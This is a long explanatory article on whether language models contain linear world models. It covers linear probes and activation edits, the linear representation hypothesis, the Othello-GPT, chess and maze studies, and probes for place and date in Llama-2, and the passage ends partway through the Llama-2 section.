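# Linear world models in language models, and whether they are evidence of general intelligence

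## What is a world model, and what makes one linear?

A world model is an AI system's internal representation of the state of whatever its data describe. If the data are lists of moves in a board game, that state is the position on the board. If the data are ordinary prose, it might include where cities are or which character is holding the keys. Some authors also require the representation to predict what happens next. A world model is linear if weighted sums of the system's internal numbers are enough to recover the facts in it.

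Researchers have found representations of this kind inside language models, the neural networks that underlie chatbots. The representations formed while the networks trained only on text or game moves, without anyone designing them in. Some researchers see them as an early step toward general reasoning, while others see structure that serves one narrow task. Part of the disagreement is about words. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, recall "heated conversations where it's not clear what people are actually arguing about".

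### How a language model computes

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, developers show it a large amount of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The training objective scores only these predictions, so it doesn't directly train the model to represent the boards, cities or people that the text describes.

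Most language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this type of network in a way that has become standard among researchers who study their internals. The network first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Attention layers carry information from one token's position to another, and the layers between them, called MLPs, process each position separately. A last step, the unembedding, turns the final list into a score for every possible next token. The numbers the network computes at a given layer for a given input are its activations. A small model may have a few hundred per token at each layer, and a large one tens of thousands.

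Each layer in a transformer reads from a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its output back in. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Information that one layer adds stays there until another layer removes it. Layers read from and write to the stream linearly, so, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole stream, and rotate the parameters that touch it to match, without changing the model's behavior. A single number in the stream therefore doesn't have to mean anything by itself, so researchers look for meaning in directions, which are particular combinations of the numbers.

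### Reading a fact and changing it

The usual tool for finding such a direction is the linear probe. It is a formula that researchers fit after training is over, without altering the model:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Here h₁ to h_d are the activations, w₁ to w_d are weights and b is a constant. Researchers run the model on many inputs for which they already know the fact, record the activations, and choose the weights and constant that predict the fact best. Then they test the probe on inputs they held back. For a yes-or-no fact, the sign of the score gives the answer. For a quantity such as latitude, the score is the prediction, and researchers often report R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for.

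Suppose a model reads stories in which a door is either open or locked, and its activation at each token has only three numbers. At the word "door" in one story, the activation is (0.5, 2, −1). A probe fitted on other stories has the weights (2, −1, 1) and the constant 0.5, and a positive score means "open". The score here is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 2 + 1 × (−1) + 0.5 = −1.5, so the probe classifies the door as locked.

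Researchers can change the encoded fact by adding a vector to the activation, an edit called an intervention. Adding (1, 0, 1) turns the activation into (1.5, 2, 0), and the score becomes 3 − 2 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the probe now classifies the door as open. To test whether the model uses this information, researchers pass the edited activation on to the remaining layers and look at what the model writes. If a story that would have continued with a search for the key now continues with someone walking through the doorway, the later layers were using that information. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, complain that the literature often conflates the claim that a fact is readable from the activations with the claim that the model uses it.

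The vector used to change a fact can differ from the list of weights used to read it, so a good probe doesn't guarantee a good edit. In the example, adding (1.5, 0, 0) would also have raised the score by 3, and adding (1, 2, 0) would not have changed it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the two are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. Suppose someone rewrote the network so that the first activation was twice as large and the later layers compensated. The edit (1, 0, 1) would have to become (2, 0, 1) to have the same effect, while the probe's first weight would have to shrink from 2 to 1.

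Researchers could also use a nonlinear probe, a small neural network that can pick up facts in more complicated encodings. In the talk *Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024), MIT computer scientist Jacob Andreas argues for keeping probes simple because a powerful probe might learn to work out the situation from the words, and its success would then be weak evidence about the language model. A weighted sum is much less able to work out the situation itself.

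### The linear representation hypothesis

The hope that weighted sums would work goes back to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that older, simpler systems assigned to words. In some of them, subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gave a result close to "queen", as though one direction stood for gender. But the pattern was less consistent than its fame suggests. Lee and colleagues cite a well-known set of embeddings that had 75% accuracy on an early test of such analogies but less than 30% on a larger one.

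The linear representation hypothesis generalizes the idea. In the form popularized by *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by several of the researchers who described the residual stream, it holds that neural networks represent the features of their input as directions in activation space. A feature can be anything from "this text is in French" to "the door is open". An activation is then a sum,

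h = b + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

in which each W is the direction for one feature and each x measures how strongly that feature is present. Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, later conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the original wording had mixed up two ideas. One is that every feature takes up a single dimension. The other, which Olah considers the deeper one, is that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. A feature could occupy a plane, say, and still be linear in that second sense.

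The sum can have more terms than the activation has numbers. A three-number activation has room for only three directions at right angles, but a space with thousands of dimensions contains an enormous number of directions that are nearly at right angles. A network can use these directions to represent more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them, which is called superposition. There is plenty of pressure toward superposition because the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons whose results it carries. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, Elhage and colleagues count about 100 times as many neurons in the preceding layers as dimensions in the stream. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) analyzes this mathematically, separating the claim that features are stored as a sum from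 the claim that a linear formula can recover them. Even when both hold, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

The strong version of the hypothesis says that every feature a network uses is linear, so one clear counterexample would refute it. The weak version says only that some features are linear, which is hard to refute because any feature that turns out not to be linear can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues think most of the literature relies on the weak version, and by their count 447 new papers used the phrase in 2025, up from 11 in 2023. Instead of asking whether the hypothesis is true in general, they propose testing claims that each name one model, one layer, one feature and one body of data. That is a sensible standard for world models too, since "the board is linear at layer 4 of this network" is a much narrower claim than "language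 models have linear world models".

### Senses of "world model"

The idea of an internal model comes from psychology. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) proposed that thought works by imitating the processes it is about. Craik defined a model as a physical system that has a similar "relation-structure" to the thing it models and works in the same way in the respects that matter. Craik's favourite example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but closely tracks the height of the tide at a given place by adding up oscillations of different frequencies. Craik wrote that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could "try out various alternatives, conclude which is the best of them". Decades later, psychologists including Johnson-Laird independently arrived at a theory closer to the case of language models. As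 *Reasoning about possibilities* recounts, they held that people understand what they hear or read by building small models of the situations it describes.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, turned the idea of trying things out internally into software. The system in Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), *World Models*, has one network that compresses each video frame of a game into a short code, and a second that predicts the next code from the current one, the agent's action and a memory of what came before. A very small controller picks the actions. Once the second network predicts well enough, the controller can practise entirely inside those predictions, which Ha and Schmidhuber call a dream, and then play the actual game. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) credits them with originating the concept. That seems too generous, since they present their work as a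 distillation of papers going back to 1990, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the lineage through Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture, also from 1990. In this tradition, a world model must predict the result of a given action, and its designers know where it is in the system because they built it as a specific component.

Most research on language models uses "world model" in a weaker sense, which doesn't require the ability to simulate actions. For Li and colleagues, a network has a world model if it represents the current state of the world in a nontrivial way, a condition that needs careful definition, and a simple function can extract that state. A network can meet either definition without meeting the other. Li and colleagues remark that the networks Ha and Schmidhuber called world models do not necessarily contain one in this weaker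 sense, and a network could represent a game board perfectly without being able to predict how a move would change it. The survey *World Models* (2026) finds no universally accepted definition and notes that people now also apply the term to video generators that don't model actions.

### Maps, orreries and simulators

Andreas suggests treating world models as a matter of degree, and asking which questions a model can be used to answer and how much work the user still has to do. Andreas illustrates this with examples from the solar system.

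A map of the planets compresses many facts. Someone can use it to work out how much farther Saturn is from the Sun than Mercury is, even if nobody has written that answer down. This makes it more useful than a lookup table, which stores fixed answers to fixed questions. But the map shows the planets at only one moment, so it doesn't show where they will be in three weeks.

An orrery is a mechanical model of the solar system. Turning its crank moves the planets together, so one can read off the date of the next eclipse. It can't handle a changed solar system, because the sizes and shapes of the orbits are built into the gears. To learn what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places, one would have to work out the new orbits by other means and rebuild the machine. A simulator that computes the gravitational forces among the bodies can answer that question as well, but it takes much more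 computation and more work to set up.

In August 2024 Andreas placed language models somewhere between maps and orreries when they generate text normally, and thought they might be starting to move past that level when they could use tools or write out intermediate steps. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognition, sorted the evidence similarly in Mitchell (2025), *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. Mitchell counted city locations recovered from a network's activations as map-like and keeping track of who is doing what in a story as closer to an orrery, but knew of little evidence at the time for detailed causal simulation. The post also asks what reads the map inside a network or a brain, since a map is useful only to someone who can read it.

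Much of the dispute arises because people use "world model" to mean different points on this scale. Researchers who use a probe to recover the current position of a game from a network's activations have found a map. Even if the map is excellent, someone who uses "world model" to mean a simulator can fairly say that nobody has found a world model.

### Two pictures of a language model

Behind the disagreement over terms lies one about what these systems are doing when they predict text.

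Some sceptics think a language model has mastered only the surface of language. On this view, it has absorbed in fine detail which words tend to accompany which, and it continues a text without representing what the text is about. The usual reference is Bender and Koller (2020). *Climbing towards NLU* argues that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot, even in principle, learn meaning. Bender and Koller imagine an octopus that eavesdrops on a conversation between two people on land and learns to use their words correctly. Because it has never met the things the words refer to, it could not pick out a coconut from other objects, however well it used the word "coconut". Other sceptics make a claim about mechanism. Mitchell cites the computer scientists Subbarao Kambhampati and Yann LeCun for the view that language models succeed largely by approximate retrieval from a vast store of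 training text.

Finding an organized map inside a network would count against the objection that the network only retrieves and recombines, but it would not by itself answer Bender and Koller's objection that nothing in the network refers to real coconuts.

In the opposing picture, a writer describes parts of a situation they have in mind, which changes according to rules of physics or social life. Andreas argues that a good way to predict the next sentence, and perhaps the only really reliable one, is to infer what situation would have produced the words so far, work out what could happen next, and put that into words. An example from the talk shows how a model can fail when it doesn't do this. In a short story, Janet says she will buy Jack a top, and Penny tells her not to, since Jack has one. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, continued that Jack "will get a top" and had Janet announce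 that she would get him one. The dialogue is fluent and on topic, but it doesn't fit the situation. (Later models handle this story correctly.) Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds a bold form of this picture. In a passage that Mitchell quotes, he calls text "a projection of the world" and says that a network trained to predict it learns a compressed, usable representation of the world behind it.

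The same network can use both surface processing and some deeper model building, on different inputs or even on the same one. Andreas suspects that language models mix the two. Correct output doesn't show how much each contributes. Li and colleagues observe that a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a giant table of move sequences, and it would be odd to say that the program had a model of the game. This is why researchers turned from what language models write to what their activations contain.

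### Why general intelligence comes into it

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many domains, including unfamiliar ones. World models matter for the unfamiliar ones, because a system can do well in familiar conditions with heuristics, local rules that usually give the right answer. Mitchell recalls a program that played the video game Breakout very well, but its performance collapsed when researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels. It had apparently learned patterns of pixels rather than a general concept of a paddle or a ball. A player with a model of how the game works should play almost as well after the change.

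For this reason many researchers think human-level AI requires some kind of world model. Quanta Magazine reported in 2025 that LeCun, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yoshua Bengio all consider world models essential. LeCun had also argued, with the philosopher Jacob Browning, that a system trained on language alone would never come near human intelligence. Anyone who holds both views has reason to care whether predicting sequences can produce a world model by itself. This is why Othello-GPT mattered so much. The small transformer was trained only to continue lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, but its activations turned out to encode the state of the board.

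If general intelligence requires a world model, finding one in a language model removes an objection to calling it generally intelligent, but doesn't show that it meets the other requirements. The world model may also be accurate but very narrow, like an orrery that reproduces eclipses correctly but represents nothing beyond the solar system.

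## How was a linear board representation found in models trained on game moves?

Board games suit this research because anyone can work out the true state of the world from the list of moves. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed chess for this purpose. Its transformers learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy, and their predictions suggested that they were keeping track of the position, but nobody had yet looked for the position in their activations. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, did so for a network trained on a simpler game, Othello. (Three of them, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, later wrote the definition of a world model given earlier.)

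### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares, which starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. The players take turns placing a disc. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the player then flips the trapped discs to that colour. Whoever has more discs at the end wins. One move can flip discs on the far side of the board, and the same disc can flip many times in a game. Working out which moves are legal therefore requires knowing the current colour of every disc, not just who placed it.

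Li and colleagues wrote each game as a list of the squares played, with one token for each of the 60 squares outside the centre. The tokens are arbitrary labels, and nothing in the input shows that B4 is next to C4, that the squares form a grid, or that there are two colours. The network, Othello-GPT, had eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. They trained one version on 20 million synthetic games, in which a program chose each move at random from the legal ones. They trained another on most of a set of about 140,000 games between people, holding back the rest for testing.

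The top prediction of the version trained on synthetic games was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time on games outside its training data. The rate was 5.17% for the version trained on human games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether the network was memorizing games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that started with it from the training data, and trained another copy on the rest. That copy still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on sequences that were not in its training data.

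They then fitted probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes reached at best 79.6% accuracy on the synthetic version, not far above the 73.3% they reached on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes reached 98.3%, compared with about 75% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but that the representation appeared "nonlinear in an essential way".

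To find out whether the network used this representation, they edited it. They picked one square, chose a new state for it, and adjusted the activation x in small steps:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board, and α sets the size of each step. This is gradient descent, as used to train networks, but it changes the activations instead of the parameters. Editing a single layer wasn't enough, because later layers can still use information from before the edit. In one example that Li and colleagues traced, the next layer restored the disc's old colour. They therefore repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth onwards.

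The researchers compared the edited board's N legal moves with the network's N highest-scoring moves, counting each wrong inclusion and each omission as an error. Measured against the edited board's legal moves, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it. On 1,000 boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This second test is more informative because no game in the training data could have contained those positions.

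Li and colleagues used the same edits to find which squares a prediction depended on. They changed the squares one at a time and recorded how much the probability of the network's most likely move fell. In the network trained on synthetic games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the one trained on human games, many other squares mattered too, as one might expect if it had learned some strategy.

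### Why the nonlinear result left room for doubt

When a nonlinear probe succeeds and a linear one fails, the network may store the board in a complicated code, or it may store simpler facts as directions, which the probe combines into the answer researchers asked for. Nanda pointed out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (March 2023) that, in the extreme case, the probe could replay the whole game itself. The poor results on untrained networks count against this extreme case, because those networks also retain some information about the moves. But they don't rule out a probe that computes only the last step, combining simpler facts that the network already stores.

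The edits raised a similar worry, because gradient descent is powerful enough to push activations into states that the network would never reach by itself. Nanda still took the edits as strong evidence that the probe had found something real, because the network went on to compute the legal moves for the altered board. But if researchers understood how the network stored the board, they should have been able to change it with a simpler method.

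If a small network represented the board in a fundamentally nonlinear way, it would have been a counterexample to the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis. Chris Olah had predicted that the probe was computing its output from an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of the Othello researchers, thought the representation was nonlinear.

Nanda found the clue in individual neurons, some of which were active on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond on odd-numbered moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were reversed. Black moves on odd turns and White on even ones, so this pattern makes sense if the neuron detects an opponent's disc on D1 and one of the current player's discs on E2, rather than specific colours. The network predicts both players' moves under the same rules, so whose disc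 it is matters more than its colour.

### One square over two turns

Suppose Black opens the game at C5, which flips the white disc on D5 to black. It is now White's turn, so D5 holds an opponent's disc and is labelled "yours". White replies at E6, which flips a disc on E5 and leaves D5 black. On Black's turn, D5 holds one of the current player's own discs, so its label changes to "mine" even though its colour is the same.

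Let the network store one number for D5, called m, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Suppose it also stores the player to move as a number t, which is +1 for Black and −1 for White. There are four cases:

| Disc on D5 | Player to move | Label | m | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | Yours | −1 | −1 |
| Black | Black | Mine | +1 | +1 |
| White | White | Mine | +1 | −1 |
| White | Black | Yours | −1 | +1 |

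A linear probe for black discs computes the score w₁m + w₂t + b. To work, it must give a positive score in the first two rows and a negative score in the last two. But the scores in each pair of rows add up to 2b, which would have to be both positive and negative, so no choice of weights can work. The product m × t is +1 for every black disc and −1 for every white one. A weighted sum can't multiply two activations, but a small neural network can do the equivalent, and Nanda guessed that the nonlinear probes had learned to do this.

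This also helps explain the linear probes' accuracy. About 53% of the squares in the test positions were empty. A probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right about 76% of the time, which is close to what the linear probes achieved.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested the new labels on the synthetic version of Othello-GPT from the original study, without retraining it. They fitted linear probes at each layer to classify squares as mine, yours or empty. On 1,000 held-out games, accuracy rose from 90.9% at the first layer to 99.6% at the seventh. In the same comparison, linear probes for black, white and empty never exceeded about 75%, and nonlinear probes for those labels peaked at 98.7%, slightly below the linear probes for mine, yours and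 empty.

The same kind of probe scored only about 35% on an untrained network, but this is a weak baseline because always answering "empty" would be right more often. Nanda and colleagues also give a better baseline of 61.8%, which comes from picking the most likely label for each square at each point in the game without looking at the moves. The 99.6% accuracy on the trained network is far above this, and above the 73% that the original study obtained from an untrained network. An error rate of 0.4% over 64 squares still means about one wrong square in every four positions.

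### Changing the board by addition

If the board is linear, it should be possible to change it without gradient descent. Nanda and colleagues added a single vector to the residual stream at each layer:

x′ = x + αp

Here p is the direction the probe learned for the desired state of the square, and α is the strength of the edit. The researchers added the "mine" direction for a square to turn an opponent's disc into one's own, and the "empty" direction to remove a disc.

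They used the same kind of test as the original study, with 1,000 cases. For flipped discs, addition cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly better than the 0.12 from gradient descent. For removed discs, it cut them from 2.73 to 0.02, compared with 0.11 from gradient descent. A direction that is good for reading a fact isn't always good for changing it, so the success of these edits adds evidence that the later layers read the board along roughly the directions that the probes found.

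The edits still had to cover several layers, as in the original study. Nanda and colleagues suggest that information from earlier layers may remain in the residual stream, or that the network may partly repair its computation after an edit. Nanda had earlier changed some positions by editing a single layer, but he had to adjust the edit's strength and the choice of layer, and he showed only a handful of examples.

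The network also encodes which discs the latest move has just flipped. Only a few squares flip on any turn, so a probe could be highly accurate by always answering "not flipped". Nanda and colleagues therefore scored their linear probe by F1, which penalizes both missed flips and false alarms, and it reached 97.1 out of 100. They then chose a disc that had just flipped and subtracted the "flipped" direction for its square, as though the flip hadn't happened. The errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. The feature therefore affects the predicted moves, but editing it works less well than editing the disc's owner.

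A record of flips would be very useful to a program that updated the board after each move. Othello-GPT can't work this way, because it has only eight layers and a game can last up to 60 moves. How it does compute the board is a separate question, and a finding complicates it: late in the game, the model often computes the legal moves before the full board.

Whether a representation counts as linear depends on what the researcher looks for, so a linear probe may fail only because the researcher chose the wrong labels. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between them. A researcher looking for the squared distance would call this representation linear, while one looking for the distance would call it nonlinear.

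### Smaller and larger networks

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, asked how small a network could be and still represent the board linearly. They trained Othello networks with one to eight layers and either one or eight attention heads per layer. Even the smallest, with one layer and one head, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and the larger ones more than 99%. In an eight-layer network, the accuracy of linear probes that classified squares as mine, yours or empty rose from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% near the end. First-layer probes were about as accurate in the smaller networks as in this one.

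Hazineh and colleagues tested whether the networks used the board by comparing two possible moves from the same position. They gave the network the second move, then edited the activations at one layer so that the probe would read the board that the first move would have produced. If the network used that board, its scores for the next move should have shifted toward those it would give after the first move. In the eight-layer network, this happened mostly for edits to the middle layers and early in the game. A network with four layers and one head gave similar results. In the one-layer networks, the edit had no such effect, even though the probe could read the board.

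The one-layer network is a clear case of information that can be read but isn't used. This is not very surprising, because the network's only layer is followed by just the final scoring step, which is essentially a weighted sum. Whether a move is legal depends on combinations of squares, such as an opponent's disc on one square and one's own disc beyond it, and a weighted sum of the squares can't capture those combinations. The same reasoning may help explain why edits at the last two layers of the eight-layer network had no effect, although the probes there were close to their most accurate.

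For *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello games: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, the largest of which have about seven billion parameters. They trained one version of each model from scratch and another that had been pretrained on ordinary text. With the full synthetic data, all of them chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates rose to roughly 3% to 6%, and with human games they were above 20%. Pretraining on text gave no consistent advantage. For example, when GPT-2 was trained on the full set of human games, its one-move error rate was 5.6% from scratch and 13.6% with pretraining.

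Because probes can pick up accidental correlations, Yuan and Søgaard compared the models with each other. They fed the same games to two models and looked for a linear map from one model's final activations to the other's. After this alignment, the similarity between pairs of models ranged from 69% to 97%. In the models they examined, the square whose embedding was closest to that of the predicted move was next to the predicted square on the board.

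They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier studies had offered, which is hard to accept because the alignment shows only that two models arrange the same games in similar ways. What the models share might be a record of recent moves or of how far the game has gone, rather than the board. The models in the alignment test had also trained on only 20,000 games each. At that stage the ones trained on synthetic games still chose illegal moves between about a quarter and two fifths of the time, so they can hardly have represented the board accurately. The probes and edits of Nanda and colleagues are more direct evidence, though they come from a single network.

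### Chess and human games

The best Othello results all came from networks trained on millions of random games. The board was much harder to recover from the version trained on human games, where even nonlinear probes peaked at about 91%. Nanda suggested the size of the representation as a possible reason. At two dimensions per square, the board takes up roughly 128 of the 512 dimensions in the residual stream. That is worthwhile for a network trained only to predict legal moves, but heuristics that use fewer dimensions might suit a network with other things to learn.

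Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that there had been too few human Othello games. Far more human chess games are available, so Karvonen trained two networks on 16 million from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many games as in the larger of the two human Othello collections. One network had eight layers and 25 million parameters, and the other had 16 layers and 50 million. They read the games one character at a time in standard chess notation and had no other information about the rules or the board. The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of the available points against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish. In a sample of 100 of these games, all had departed from the training data by the tenth turn.

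A linear probe assigned each square one of 13 labels: empty, or one of six kinds of piece belonging to either player. As in Othello, Karvonen labelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours". The probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the larger network and 99.1% in the smaller one, compared with about 75% in untrained networks. So a model can learn a linear board representation from human games, at least when there are enough of them. Chess may also be easier to track than Othello, as Nanda had argued, because its pieces never change colour.

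To test whether the networks used their internal board, Karvonen removed from it the piece that a network was about to move, for instance by subtracting the "my pawn" direction for the square C2. The text of the game stayed the same. Without the edit, about 41% of the network's moves were legal on the board with the piece missing, since its move often used that piece. With the edit, 92% of the larger network's moves were legal, and about 90% of the smaller one's.

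The edit did more than stop the network from moving the removed piece. The edited network also moved other pieces onto that piece's square, which was still occupied on the original board, so the share of moves that were legal on that board fell from 99.9% to 85.4%. This is what one would expect if the network now represented the square as empty. However, removing the pawn on C2 also made the other pawns less distinct in the probe's reading.

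Human games, unlike random ones, have players of different strength. Karvonen trained a probe to distinguish players with Elo ratings (the standard chess rating) below 1550 from those above 2050. Its accuracy was 90.5% on the larger network and 69.3% on an untrained one. An estimate of skill helps predict a player's next move, although skill isn't part of the board or stated explicitly in the moves.

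The networks also used this skill estimate. Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games between strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak ones, and added the resulting vector to the network's activations while it played. This raised the larger network's win rate only slightly in normal games, from 69.6% to 72.3%, but raised it from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. The random openings probably resembled weak play, and the network continued in the same style. The skill probe classified 99.4% of these openings as low-skill, which supports this explanation.

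These experiments establish that the chess networks have a linear board representation, but not how they compute it. Mei's *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* has since proposed an algorithm for this computation.

### Mazes

*Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) examines networks trained to solve mazes. The input lists every pair of neighbouring cells with an open passage between them, in random order, followed by a start and a target. The network must then write out the shortest path. Unlike in Othello, the text already contains all the facts about the maze, so the network doesn't have to infer them, though it might gather them into one place.

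Ivanitskiy and colleagues fitted linear probes to the activation at a single token, the marker that opens the path, to predict whether each side of each cell had a wall. In their best networks, the probes recovered the maze with more than 90% accuracy, usually at the second layer. This accuracy is slightly inflated because the outer walls are always present. The best network had about 9.6 million parameters and wrote an exactly correct path for 82% of new six-by-six mazes. During training, its performance improved most sharply at the same time as the probes became able to recover the maze.

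A smaller network, trained only on mazes without forks, never developed a clear linear map. Some other networks solved mazes well without a linear map that the probes could find, so decent performance doesn't require one. Ivanitskiy and colleagues called their evidence that the networks used the map "suggestive but incomplete", and attempts to edit the map with directions from linear probes had little success.

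Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for this in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. They trained two larger networks, of about 19 million parameters each, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of their mazes. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions out of a large collection. Researchers can examine these directions afterwards to see what each one stands for, without deciding beforehand which facts to look for, as they must with a probe.

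The two networks stored the same facts differently. One used a single direction for each passage in the maze, while the other used two, one specific to the passage and one shared by all passages. A linear probe finds only one direction per passage, so an edit based on it would also disturb the shared direction. Spies and colleagues think this is why the earlier edits failed. The difference seems to come from how the networks encode the order of the tokens, a design choice unrelated to mazes.

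Using the directions from the autoencoder, Spies and colleagues could add a passage to the internal maze, and the network would plan a path through it. Adding passages worked better than removing them. In the network with two directions per passage, adding one worked in 35% of cases, while removing one never did. But the failed removals are weak evidence about the map, because the test mazes for removal had one more passage than that network had seen in training, and it couldn't handle longer lists of passages. The network could sometimes use an extra passage added directly to its activations, even though it failed when the same passage was written in the input.

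## Do models trained on ordinary text contain linear maps of the real world?

Othello-GPT was trained on millions of games in which every move depended on the state of one small board. Ordinary text describes countless situations, mostly in fragments, and a model can predict much of it without representing where anything is. The board-game results therefore don't show whether a large language model will form a map of anything.

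Three studies from 2021 hinted that models trained on ordinary text might contain linear maps of the real world. Li, Nye and Andreas showed that linear probes could read the changing properties and relations of the things a passage mentions from a model's internal representations. Abdou and colleagues found that models' representations of colour words partly mirror how people perceive colours, and Patel and Pavlick found similar structure for colours and for spatial terms such as directions. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, took the idea of a world model more literally and tried to extract a map of the Earth.

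### Places and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark worked mainly with Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They compiled six datasets of names and headlines. Three contain places: cities, lakes and buildings around the world; places in the United States; and places in New York City. The other three contain historical figures with their year of death; songs, films and books with their release date; and *New York Times* headlines with their publication date. They gave each name or headline to the model and recorded the residual stream at its last token in every layer.

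Their probes were linear, fitted by a method called ridge regression:

Ŵ = argmin ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

Each row of A holds the activations for one name, and the same row of Y holds the true latitude and longitude, or the date. W contains the weights. The first term is the total squared error of the predictions, and the second is a penalty on large weights, with strength λ. The penalty matters because the largest model has 8,192 activations per layer, and a probe with that many weights for each coordinate could fit accidental features of the names it was trained on. The expression on the right gives the best weights without step-by-step training.

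The table gives R² on names that the probes had not seen, at a layer 60% of the way through each model.

| Dataset | Names | 7B, linear | 70B, linear | 70B, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
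| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The nonlinear probes, which had 256 neurons each, hardly improved on the linear ones and sometimes did worse. In the first Othello study, the gap between the two kinds of probe was large because the researchers had chosen the wrong labels. Latitude, longitude and calendar dates seem reasonable labels for what Llama-2 encodes.

Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking the model for a place's coordinates before giving its name made almost no difference, so the model seems to recall the location whenever it reads the name. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy more than Gurnee and Tegmark expected.

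An R² of 0.911 leaves about 9% of the variation unexplained, so the typical error is about 30% of the standard deviation (the square root of 0.089 is 0.298). If the longitudes in the data had a standard deviation of 70 degrees, the typical error would be about 21 degrees, or more than 2,000 km at the equator. A map like this is good at the scale of continents and regions. Even the largest model's activations gave a poor map of places within New York City, although Gurnee and Tegmark point out that most of those places are obscure. More recent models are still weak on fine detail in their written answers. Bao and Qi (2026), in *UrbanGeoEval*, tested 18 widely used models on city-scale questions and found severe geographic biases and gaps in resolution.

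### A map or a list of countries?

Gurnee and Tegmark raised a serious worry about their own result. Suppose that Llama-2 doesn't represent location at all, but has a separate direction for each country, which is active when a place is in that country. A probe could then compute latitude as

latitude = 46 × (in France) + 62 × (in Norway) + 25 × (in Libya) + …

where each bracket is 1 or 0. Every French town would land in the middle of France, and R² could still be high, because most of the variation in the world dataset is between countries. The model would know only which country each place is in. The probe would have learned where the countries are from the coordinates that researchers gave it.

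To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark removed one country from the probe's training data, refitted the probe, and checked where it put places in that country. A probe that only adds up country labels can't learn the weight for a country missing from its training data. They scored the predictions by proximity error. For Oslo, this is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to the real Oslo than Oslo's own predicted position is. A perfect score is 0, and random guessing gives 0.5.

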